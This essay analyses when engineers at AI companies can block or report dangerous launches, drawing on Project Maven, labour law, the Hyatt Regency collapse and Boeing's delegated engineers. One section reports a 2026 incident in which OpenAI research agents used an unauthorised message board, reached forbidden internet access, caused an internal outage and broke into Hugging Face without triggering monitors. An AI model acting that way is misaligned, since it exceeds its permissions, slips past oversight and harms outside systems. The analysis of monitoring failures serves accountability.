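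The formula for refusals assumes that all six engineers are equally likely to refuse. Suppose instead that five would refuse 90 percent of the time and the sixth only 10 percent. The average rises to 77 percent, but the chance that all six refuse is only 6 percent. A manager who knows the team will ask the sixth engineer. A refusal duty therefore works only if the most compliant person with access follows it. A penalty that leads all her colleagues to refuse may change nothing if she still agrees to do the work.

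### Shared decisions, scarce skills and delay

Colleagues rarely decide independently, because they read the same test results, talk to each other and see what happens to the first person who refuses. Suppose each of six engineers has a 0.7 probability of refusing and a 0.2 probability of reporting, and that half the time all six make the same choice. Compared with fully independent decisions, the chance that all six refuse and block the launch rises from 12 to 41 percent, but the chance of at least one report falls from 74 to 47 percent, because all six stay silent more often. Lawmakers who rely on refusals should therefore want engineers to confer, while those who rely on reports should give each engineer a way to report without consulting anyone.

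Refusals are more likely to stop the work when few people have the skills to do it, because fewer people need to refuse. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of researchers who have great influence over OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies cannot easily replace them. Competition for the most sought-after has pushed their pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. If only two people understand part of a training method, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of refusing, the chance that both refuse is 49 percent.

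However, these researchers are hardest to replace early in development, months before anyone can test the finished model. Once the model has failed a test, much of the remaining work is the launch, which any of several release engineers can do. So the people with the most power to block the work often have to decide whether to refuse before they have good evidence of danger.

Refusals can also delay a launch that they do not prevent. If a manager asks the six engineers one at a time, and each refuses with probability 0.7, the manager will meet about two refusals on average before someone agrees or nobody is left to ask. If each refusal delays the launch by three days, the average total delay is about six days. Replacing a release engineer might take only an hour, because her colleagues already know the system, while replacing a specialist researcher might take months. The delay is useful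 if someone uses it to repeat the test or if a regulator is already reading a colleague's report.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

An engineer who knows that five colleagues could launch the model may decide that refusing is pointless. *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, a 1975 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, examines this excuse (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). Its main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down.

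Glover thinks most people would not take seriously the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway, because a hired killer or a police torturer could use it too. But he thinks anyone who judges actions entirely or mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to refute.

He does not think it helps to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he points out that the answer depends on how one describes the act. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But this scientist is taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and if everyone in that position did the same, the outcome would not change.

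Glover finds an argument from side effects more promising. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere that his replacement might not have done. His refusal might make the work slightly less respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, and he could campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also describes "spirals", in which each person's choice affects how many others make the same choice. One engineer's refusal might encourage a second, and two might encourage a third, although nobody can say in advance how many refusals would start a spiral.

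Some engineers might prefer to stay and work slowly. Glover considers a scientist who takes the job partly to do it badly, but not badly enough to be fired. Glover warns that someone who lies at work every day may find it hard not to lie elsewhere.

The excuse also depends on the engineer knowing what her colleagues will do. In the example with six engineers, her refusal is decisive only if the other five also refuse, and the chance of that is 0.7^5, or 16.8 percent. She is probably right that someone else would launch the model, but if the launch would cause $2 billion of harm, a 16.8 percent chance of preventing it is worth $336 million. If each colleague would refuse only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls to 0.032 percent and its value to $640,000, which is less than the $1 million that refusing cost the engineer in the earlier example. So the excuse is much stronger in a company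 where hardly anyone would refuse than in one where many people might.

An engineer deciding whether to refuse may misjudge her replacement. A colleague might agree to launch the model but insist on better monitoring, or might leave out precautions she would have taken. If she expects the colleague to take fewer precautions, she has a reason to stay and do the work carefully herself.

An engineer who is told that others will do the work anyway can also reply that her refusal may delay it. Glover separates outcomes that either happen or don't, such as winning an election, from harms that come in degrees, such as the length of a power cut when people ignore a request to save electricity. He argues that a person's share of the second kind of harm counts even if it is too small for anyone to notice. He imagines a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls.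 No villager can feel the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. A launch is more like an election, but the speed of research is a matter of degree, so a researcher who withdraws from a dangerous project may slow it a little even though others continue.

If all six engineers would comply, each can say that her own refusal would have changed nothing, although six refusals would have stopped the launch. The philosopher Derek Parfit once argued that it is a mistake to ignore the effects of what people do together, but he withdrew the claim in *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), an unfinished draft, writing that "the mistake was mine". On his revised view, nobody ever needs to appeal to those joint effects.

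Many people would say that taking part is wrong whatever the effects. Glover calls a version of this view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist. In his Nobel lecture, Solzhenitsyn said that a person can refuse to take part in lies even if lies go on to rule the world. Glover objects that people who follow the principle may protect their own integrity in ways that leave others worse off. He still admires many of them and notes that Solzhenitsyn's own example probably did more good than anyone could measure.

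A legislature could hold a replaceable engineer liable without settling this dispute, just as a getaway driver is guilty even if the robbers had a second driver waiting. Jurors might be more lenient. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) proposes a model of how people judge responsibility, which predicts that they will hold a person more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. If jurors reason this way, an engineer whose colleagues could have launched the AI model has less reason to fear a conviction.

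### Google and Project Maven

Engineers can make themselves harder to replace by refusing together. Early in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps sensitive computers physically separate from other networks. The feature would have helped Google win military contracts. After hearing their objections, the senior executive Urs Hölzle said the company would postpone the feature, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Another of Bloomberg's sources said only that the engineers had reduced its scope.

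Nine engineers' refusal delayed Google, even though the company employed thousands of others and should have been able to replace them easily. The nine were influential, and managers may have worried about what their colleagues would do next. The refusal delayed the government less. Engadget's *Google staff reportedly refused to work on government security tool* (2018) notes that Microsoft and Amazon already had products with the higher security rating that Google lacked.

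The nine engineers also encouraged a larger protest, which broadly fits Glover's account of spirals. Under Project Maven, the Pentagon was using Google's AI tools to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and to adopt and enforce a policy of never building "warfare technology" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018).

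In their letter, they anticipated the objection that other companies would do the work, and replied that the participation of Microsoft and Amazon "doesn't make this any less risky for Google" (Common Dreams, 2018). They were making an argument about Google's reputation and values, not denying that the Pentagon could go elsewhere.

Fortune (2018) reported that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud division, told staff in June 2018 that the Project Maven contract would end in March 2019 and that Google would not seek another. At least a dozen employees had resigned by then. Google finished the contract instead of cancelling it. Also in June 2018, it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, which partly met the second demand. It dropped that pledge in February 2025. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other companies, including Palantir.

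The 4,000 signatories told managers that they objected, but most did not refuse any work. Managers had to guess how many would resign or stop work if the company ignored them. A petition can influence a company this way without blocking any task, but the company may later decide that its staff are bluffing.

Google signed another Pentagon contract, for classified work, in April 2026 despite strong opposition from employees. People quoted in Fortune (2026) thought automation and smaller workforces had made it harder to organise the kind of resistance that ended Google's part in Maven. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind in London, used sick leave and holiday to stage a one-person stoppage the day after Google announced the contract. She resigned in October and concluded that petitions had not been enough, saying "We should have gone on strike this year" (HR NEWS, *The DeepMind Engineer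 Who Quit Over Gaza*).

When employees refuse work, a rival company's staff can also replace them. In a separate letter in 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI accused the US government of pressing AI companies to drop their limits on military use by making each fear that another would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They hoped that publishing their position would make refusals at one company more likely to lead to refusals at the other.

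### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest joint statement by AI company employees, was published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day and more than 1,200 soon afterward. It asked only that the US government back international work on technical and governance tools for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. The signatories did not call for a pause or threaten to stop work, and the statement did not ask employees to refuse anything.

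Replaceability is a problem for companies as well as engineers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If three developers could each build a dangerous model, and a required sign-off gave each an independent 70 percent chance of holding its model back, the chance that all three models would be held back is only 34 percent.

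The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatures are therefore poor evidence of what engineers would do against their employers' wishes. Even so, many signatories were cautious enough to sign anonymously. GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when 267 of the signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous.

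Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of pacing development, while Meta declined to comment. Researchers told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI toward supporting regulation, including an auditing bill in California. OpenAI said its positions followed from what it was seeing in its own technology, so it is hard to tell how much the staff pressure achieved.

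On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that the accusations now seem false and that the company wanted to make an example of someone after a leak. Whoever is right, the fired employees' colleagues have learned that even researchers who are hard to replace can lose their jobs.

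### Whether US labour law protects a joint refusal

The National Labor Relations Act protects American employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In NLRB v. Washington Aluminum (1962), the Supreme Court protected seven workers who walked out of a machine shop because it was bitterly cold. The Act is much less helpful to employees trying to protect someone else. In Orchard Park Health Care Center (2004), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled against nursing-home staff who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, on the ground that they were concerned about the patients rather than their own working conditions.

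Six engineers who refused to launch a model because it might help criminals attack hospitals would be more like the nursing-home staff than the machinists. The danger is to outsiders, and the launch would barely change the engineers' own jobs. Astral Codex Ten suggests that staff could often connect safety to working conditions, for example by demanding whistleblower protection or a larger safety team. They could also object to automated AI research because it might eliminate their jobs. These connections are plausible for general demands but much weaker for a refusal to release one model.

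If the engineers stayed at work and refused only the launch, the National Labor Relations Board and the courts would generally treat this as a partial strike. The National Labor Relations Act does not protect partial strikes, because employees cannot choose which tasks to do while drawing their normal pay. The engineers would be safer if they stopped work altogether over a workplace demand, but even then the company could hire permanent replacements. The Act also excludes supervisors, and some of the most influential researchers manage teams. State laws that protect refusals might still cover each engineer individually.

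Astral Codex Ten argues that the lack of legal protection matters little, because companies would be reluctant to fire dozens of researchers who would be hard to replace. That may be true of leading researchers, but a company could dismiss six release engineers and train others fairly quickly. The post also proposes that employees at rival companies agree to refuse the same work. If OpenAI's managers said they had to adopt a design that made a model harder to monitor because Anthropic would otherwise do so first, OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff to refuse it too. The post concedes that such a deal might be legally borderline, and that Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still build the model.

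### AI agents as substitutes

Managers could also get around a refusal by giving the work to AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic produced these figures and used its own models to rate who was leading the research, so they are weaker evidence than an outside measurement. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI expects AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028.

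If an agent can also launch the model, the formula for refusals must be multiplied by the agent's probability of refusing. If six engineers would each refuse with probability 0.7, the chance that they all refuse is 12 percent. Adding an agent that would refuse 5 percent of the time lowers the chance that all seven refuse to 0.6 percent. The company could also reword the request or retrain the agent. An agent might refuse more often than this, since developers train models to decline some harmful requests, but the company planning the launch would control that training.

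However, the figures for code and research do not show that agents can replace a release engineer, because an agent that writes most of the code for a launch may not have permission to start it. Anthropic describes the research that Claude leads as work under human supervision, and a company can let agents write software while requiring people to approve changes and letting only people hold the credentials for the release system. An engineer who controls one of these steps can still refuse, even if an agent did everything before it. But the company decides who has access, and unless the law required a person to approve the launch, it could give her credentials to an agent after she refused.

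Automation also reduces the number of people who might report. Suppose agents take over most of the work on a launch and the team shrinks from six to two. If the agents cannot start the launch themselves, the chance that refusals block it rises from 12 to 49 percent, because the company has fewer people to ask. The chance of at least one report falls from 74 to 36 percent. If the agents can start the launch, the two engineers can no longer block it by refusing, and they are still the only people who might report it.

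## What one engineer can know about the whole system

An engineer who holds the only credentials for a launch can stop it, but she may not know whether she should. She works on one part of the system, and the danger may come from a part another team built or a use nobody at the company planned.

### Many hands

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of assigning responsibility for a result that many people contributed to. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described it in government, where so many officials shape a policy that it is hard to blame any of them. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each official caused and whether the official acted voluntarily. On a test of this kind, people are responsible for an outcome if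 they helped to cause it and did not act under compulsion or in ignorance.

Suppose a data engineer filters text for a model that criminals later use to attack a hospital. She helped cause the attack, and nobody forced her to do the work. Her best excuse is that she did not know what the model would be able to do.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in the 1990s. She added three other barriers to accountability: developers dismiss harmful errors as inevitable bugs, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, revisits the four barriers for machine learning.

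One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Fritz Hager, a physicist at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, helped find one of the software faults by working with the machine's operator until they could reproduce it. The fault appeared only when an experienced operator corrected an entry very quickly. Someone checking the software alone could easily have missed it, because it depended on how people used the finished machine.

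Because the work is modular, engineers often do not know how their components will be used. An engineer can improve a component that turns speech into text without knowing whether a customer will use it to caption lectures or to monitor phone calls. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*. Many did not think it was their job, or within their power, to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines. Some thought the work belonged to whoever came before or after them in the chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the study as finding that engineers take responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere. The interviews can show how engineers explain their responsibilities, but not how common each view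 is or what the same people would do if they learned of a serious danger.

*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reports older interviews with a similar result. The developers wanted to prevent harm but left the main responsibility to their users. One developer, who worked on healthcare AI, took this more personally, feeling directly responsible for the well-being of some users. That is only one person, but it fits the idea that engineers feel less responsible when they cannot see whom their work affects.

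More recent papers are largely theoretical. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that when several roles, teams and levels of management share responsibility, nobody may be answerable for the result. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to find out where something went wrong or who could fix it.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a business using an AI system may not know about a risk. A supplier may know about the risk but not disclose it, probably for commercial confidentiality. The supplier may not know that it created the risk. Or the risk may arise only when components from different suppliers interact. Teams within one developer can be ignorant of risks for the same reasons. An engineer with the right to question another team can overcome its secrecy, and more testing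 may uncover a risk that the team missed. But if the risk comes from an interaction, she could examine her own component perfectly and find nothing wrong.

The paper would allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. At an AI developer, these are often split among different people. A release engineer controls the launch but may know little about the model, while an evaluation engineer may know the model well and have no control over the launch.

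### When a warning sign justifies a refusal

An engineer with incomplete information can make two mistakes: she can block a safe model or let a dangerous one through. Let d be the probability that the model is dangerous, B the benefit lost by blocking a safe model, and H the net harm avoided by blocking a dangerous one. H is a net figure because even a dangerous model might do some good. A refusal that stops the launch avoids d × H of harm on average and loses (1 − d) × B of benefit, so it is justified when d × H is the larger amount. Rearranged, the condition is:

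d > B / (B + H)

If a dangerous release would do $2 billion of net harm and a safe one would bring $500 million of benefit, the threshold is 500/2,500, or 20 percent.

Suppose that 1 percent of models at this stage are dangerous, and that an engineer notices a warning sign that is five times as likely to appear in a dangerous model as in a safe one, for example in half of dangerous models and a tenth of safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 50 of those show the sign, but so do 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. The probability that a model with the sign is dangerous is therefore 50/1,040, or about 5 percent. The table extends the calculation to other independent signs of the same strength.

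| Independent signs | Dangerous models showing all of them | Safe models showing all of them | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 1 | 50 | 990 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 25 | 99 | 20.2% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 9.9 | 55.8% |

An engineer who has seen only one sign should put the chance of danger at about 5 percent and should not refuse. Her refusal would avoid about $96 million of expected harm but lose about $476 million of expected benefit. If three engineers each see a different sign and each correctly reason this way, the launch goes ahead, even though the chance of danger given all three signs is about 56 percent. If they all report what they saw to the same person, that person can combine the evidence and block the launch. Engineers who decide separately whether to refuse cannot do this, because each knows only about her own sign.

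Lawmakers could instead tell engineers to refuse on a single warning sign. If all three engineers had to approve a launch, this rule would block 87.5 percent of dangerous models but also 27 percent of safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, the engineers would stop about 88 dangerous ones and nearly 2,700 safe ones. A duty to report a 5 percent chance of danger would do much less damage, which supports the low threshold in British money-laundering law.

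The 56 percent figure assumes the signs are independent, meaning that among dangerous models, and separately among safe ones, seeing one sign makes the others no more likely. If all three engineers read the same test result, their three reports contain one piece of evidence, and the probability of danger is still about 5 percent. If the signs partly overlap, so that the second and third each only double the odds of danger once the first is known, the probability reaches about 17 percent, just below the threshold. The recipient therefore has to ask where each engineer got her information. Engineers may also influence each other if they discuss their suspicions first, so it would be better to collect each engineer's report before any discussion.

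The recipient should also count the engineers who looked and saw nothing. If two engineers report a sign and the third has not looked, the probability that the model is dangerous is about 20 percent. If the third has looked and found no sign, the probability falls to about 12 percent, because engineers more often find no sign in a safe model than in a dangerous one. A system that collects only alarms would therefore overestimate the danger.

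Combining reports can be even more useful than the table suggests when a danger comes from an interaction. One team might give a model a way to store files, and another might give it a way to download software. Each feature could be harmless alone, so neither team would have a warning sign to report. Someone who knew about both might see that the model could use them together to reach the internet.

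### The engineer who sealed the Hyatt Regency drawings

Construction law brings scattered knowledge together in another way, by making one engineer answerable for the design. On 17 July 1981 two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186 (*Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors*, Missouri Court of Appeals, 1988).

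The original design hung both walkways from the same long steel rods. The company making the steel parts proposed using two sets of shorter rods, one to hang the upper walkway from the roof and one to hang the lower walkway from the upper. The upper walkway's beams then had to carry both walkways, which doubled the load on their connections to the rods.

Structure magazine reports that Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, approved the change without confirming that it was acceptable. He also never reviewed the steel company's detailed drawings, although his firm's policies required it. Jack Gillum, the engineer of record, had put his professional seal on the structural drawings. Both men lost their Missouri engineering licences. The court upheld the discipline, finding that Duncan had shown "conscious indifference" to a duty he could not delegate. It found Gillum grossly negligent because,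 as Structure quotes the court, he had failed to make sure that the designs were sound before sealing them, or that anyone adequately reviewed the steel company's drawings.

Gillum could let other people do the calculations, but he remained responsible for whether they were right. Not knowing about the fault did not excuse him, because his seal made him responsible for finding it. An engineer in that position has a strong reason to collect what everyone else knows, and can withhold the seal until they provide it. The evidence therefore reaches someone who also has the power to refuse.

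An engineer who seals a drawing is not always legally responsible for the whole project. Missouri requires engineers to seal all final technical submissions, but the Missouri Revised Statutes' *Personal seal, how used* lets an engineer specify which parts a seal covers and disclaim responsibility for the rest. The statutes also do not require anyone to seal incomplete documents. The financial consequences of sealing are less settled than the professional ones. *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability* notes that people suing engineers often cite Duncan's case to argue that a seal alone creates a duty, but the case was about licences, not damages.

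Some proposals for AI adopt the engineer's seal. It would be hard to use honestly, because a structural engineer can calculate before construction whether a connection will hold, while AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. They can predict fairly well how a larger model will score on its training task, but not which skills it will have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company runs cybersecurity evaluations partly to learn what its models can do. Before training, nobody could honestly certify that a model would be unable to attack a computer network.

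After training, an engineer could certify more, but still could not certify that the model was safe. A test may miss a dangerous ability because the testers asked in the wrong way or gave the model too little time. Users may also connect the released model to tools the testers never tried. In the Hyatt case, a routine calculation would have exposed the overloaded connections, so the court could say what a competent engineer should have found. Experts on AI testing do not yet agree on an equivalent calculation.

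An AI engineer could honestly give a narrower seal. She could certify that her team ran the required tests on the version the company planned to release, recorded the results accurately and switched on the required monitoring. Missouri's rule on partial seals would suit this. However, if five engineers each seal one part, nobody is responsible for how the parts interact, and the problem of many hands returns. A lead engineer could certify that the five parts covered the whole system, that she had read all five reports and that she had investigated any conflict between them. She would be responsible for bringing the evidence together, which she can control, but would not have to guarantee what the model will do.

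### Who saw what before the Hugging Face breach

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, reviews and news reports described earlier signs that different OpenAI employees had seen.

| When | Who | What they saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before the breach | Two employees | Poor monitoring of models during tests | Executives told them that testing had to move quickly |
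| Late May | An internal team | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and internet access that the rules forbade | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July response |
| 27 June | On-call staff | An alert that they traced to agents using the message board | They let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | The security team and its leaders | An outage that the agents had caused in an internal software store | They removed a known weakness, rebuilt the store and let evaluations resume |
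| 8–13 July | Researchers running the evaluation | No alert from the monitoring systems | The agents broke into Hugging Face |

The first row comes from The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, whose reporters saw the messages. OpenAI replied that it takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. The May and early July events come from OpenAI's account, and the June alert is described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the monitoring failed to alert the researchers and that the company learned of the breach only a week after it happened.

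A duty to refuse that depends on knowledge would have had little effect on those researchers, because nothing had alerted them to the danger. The on-call staff in June were in a better position to refuse because they had received an alert, had traced it to the agents, and could apparently decide whether the evaluation continued.

Their decision looks worse if stopping would have cost little. Pausing an internal test usually costs much less than cancelling a release, so a smaller risk is enough to justify it. If a pause would have cost $1 million and a breach would have done $50 million of harm, pausing was justified once the probability of a breach exceeded 1/51, or about 2 percent. One sign that raised that probability from 1 percent to 5 percent would have been enough, without anyone else's evidence. These amounts are invented, but they show why a single engineer can more often justify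 a short pause in a test than a refusal to release a finished model.

The signs in May and June both concerned the message board, so they were not independent, but someone who knew about both would have seen that the agents were still using an unauthorised channel a month after the first sighting. The leaders who handled the July outage treated it as a security problem with one piece of software, partly because they did not know that agents had been communicating through that software. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends monitoring agents across sessions, since some activity looks suspicious only when investigators view it together.

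Jake Williams, an outside security specialist quoted by IANS, says OpenAI's security team clearly knew that agents were exploiting the software store, and calls the failure to add monitoring "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI says its leaders did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Both accounts could be true, because the security team could have known that agents had attacked the store without knowing why. Williams's criticism would still apply, because the attack alone was a good reason to watch the agents more closely when the tests resumed.

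The two employees warned people with the authority to act that monitoring was inadequate, but they had not predicted an attack on Hugging Face. A rule against starting a test without specified monitoring could have turned their general worry into a condition an engineer could check.

Some evidence was outside the company. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher later found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called this a "clear warning sign". Such signs are easier to recognise after a breach, and no engineer could have cited activity that OpenAI had not noticed as a reason to refuse.

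The public record also contains more about the agents than about the staff. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to review the incident, but only for 7 to 13 July. The account of who knew what in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR has since asked for independent investigators to be able to interview staff. Without interviews, outsiders cannot tell whether the team that noticed the problem in May told anyone or, if it did, whether those people understood.

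If engineers fear retaliation, whoever receives their reports will have fewer to combine. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety employees OpenAI fired in October, argue in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people in their jobs "see risks before anyone else". They say their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, but two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and saw closely how the company handled such evidence.

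Even if every employee had reported promptly inside the company, the law might not have required OpenAI to pass the warnings on. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never released the internal research model that did most of the damage. A reporting duty for engineers would also need to cover internal testing.

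### Liability for knowledge and the reward for ignorance

If a penalty applied only to engineers who knew of a danger, engineers would have a reason not to read the evaluation report. Managers may encourage this, since uninformed engineers have fewer grounds to refuse. The penalty would then reduce the number of people who could recognise the danger.

American law treats some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a company had copied another firm's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that the company could not escape liability by claiming not to know about the patent. Under the Court's test, wilful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

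This doctrine would cover an engineer who heard that a model had failed its test and then deleted the report unread. It would not cover most of the engineers in the pooling example, because someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of danger does not believe that danger is highly probable. It also would not cover an engineer who never thought to ask.

A duty to inquire penalizes engineers for failing to look, so they no longer gain by staying ignorant. Suppose an engineer who reads the evaluation report has a 5 percent chance of finding a danger that would make her refuse, and that refusing would cost her $1 million. Reading the report then costs her $50,000 on average. If the law penalizes her only for failing to act on dangers she knows about, not reading it costs her nothing. If the law also penalizes her for not reading it, and the company's records give the authorities a 50 percent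 chance of catching her, a penalty slightly above $100,000 makes reading cheaper.

That penalty is far smaller than the $50 million one in the earlier example, because an unopened report leaves a record and most reports contain nothing she would have to act on. But it only makes her read the reports. If she finds a danger, she still stands to lose just as much by refusing, and the law needs some other way to make her refuse or report it.

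Duncan's case shows how such a duty works in an established profession. He failed in his duty to review the drawings, so the court did not have to find that he knew the connections were too weak. British money-laundering law treats bank staff who overlook grounds for suspicion in a similar way.

No AI engineer could fulfil a duty to investigate everything, and a thousand engineers repeating each other's inquiries would take more time than the inquiries were worth. Lawmakers could limit the duty to specified steps. A release engineer might have to read the evaluation summary, confirm that it described the version she was about to launch, and ask the lead evaluator whether any serious concern remained open. She could complete these steps in an hour, and an investigator could later check that she had. She might still read carelessly or accept a vague answer. General Motors' lawyers had a written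 duty to raise unresolved safety problems and did not do so for years, so a written duty may change little without penalties or regular checks.

The company could also make the duty ineffective by restricting access to the test results. An engineer who has to ask therefore needs a right to an answer, and a manager who withholds or falsifies it should be the one penalised. Questions about how several parts interact need to go to someone with wider access than any one engineer has. *What's my role?* (2024) cites Thompson's proposal for additional oversight bodies, with conflicting responsibilities given to separate organisations. In an AI company, this would mean sending reports to people who can see every team's results and do not have to meet the launch date.

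## Employees whose approval the law requires

Aircraft makers, medicine manufacturers and gas utilities already employ people who can legally block their own employer, because the next step may not go ahead until they approve it. In the earlier example, requiring an engineer's sign-off made a blocked launch much more likely, but only on the assumption that the engineer would be as willing to refuse as before. A company that needs one person's signature has a strong reason to pressure that person, and the experience of these industries gives some idea of how well the power to block survives that pressure.

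### Boeing's delegated engineers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, relies on manufacturers' employees to do part of its work. Rules from 2005 let it grant a company an Organization Designation Authorization, and Boeing has had one since 2009. More than 1,000 Boeing employees belong to the unit that acts for the FAA, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the 2024 report of an expert panel that Congress ordered. Some of these employees approve designs and witness tests, while others inspect finished aircraft and issue airworthiness certificates.

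An airline cannot fly a new aircraft without an airworthiness certificate, so a Boeing employee who inspects aircraft for the FAA can hold up a delivery by withholding one. She must act independently of Boeing when she does this work, and Boeing must give her enough authority for it and keep her other duties from interfering. She commits a crime if she knowingly certifies something false, but an honest misjudgment is more likely to cost her the right to act for the FAA.

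In November 2016, during the certification of the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed these employees about pressure at work. A whistleblower gave the results to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, which included them in its 2020 report on the aircraft. More than 520 people took part. Of those who responded, 39 percent had perceived undue pressure, and 80 percent of that group had perceived it more than once. Twenty-nine percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The causes they named included heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of having two roles.

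Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* notes that the survey covered staff working on a range of airliners, so these figures are not specific to the 737 MAX. More than 80 percent of respondents were confident that they could address concerns about pressure, according to Business Insider, and Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that 97 percent understood how to report it. However, an employee can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to. The results also cover the pressure employees felt, not the approvals they gave, so they don't show how often employees signed when they should have refused.

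The House committee found four cases in which delegated employees had failed to represent the FAA's interests on the 737 MAX. Three involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

- In 2013 a delegated employee agreed to a plan not to emphasise MCAS as a new function. Boeing feared that doing so would bring more certification work and more pilot training.
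- Four delegated employees knew that a test pilot in a simulator had needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and that he had found the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2016 another raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation of MCAS and about faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes. His colleagues did not properly address them, and he did not take them to the FAA.
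- Another knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a cockpit alert that did not work, and did nothing to inform the FAA.

Not all of this broke FAA rules. In most of these cases the employees had failed to report something, not failed to refuse. A delegated engineer can refuse to approve a design that breaks a regulation, but if no regulation covers the danger, she may have no grounds to refuse. The regulator then learns of the danger only if she has a duty to report it or chooses to.

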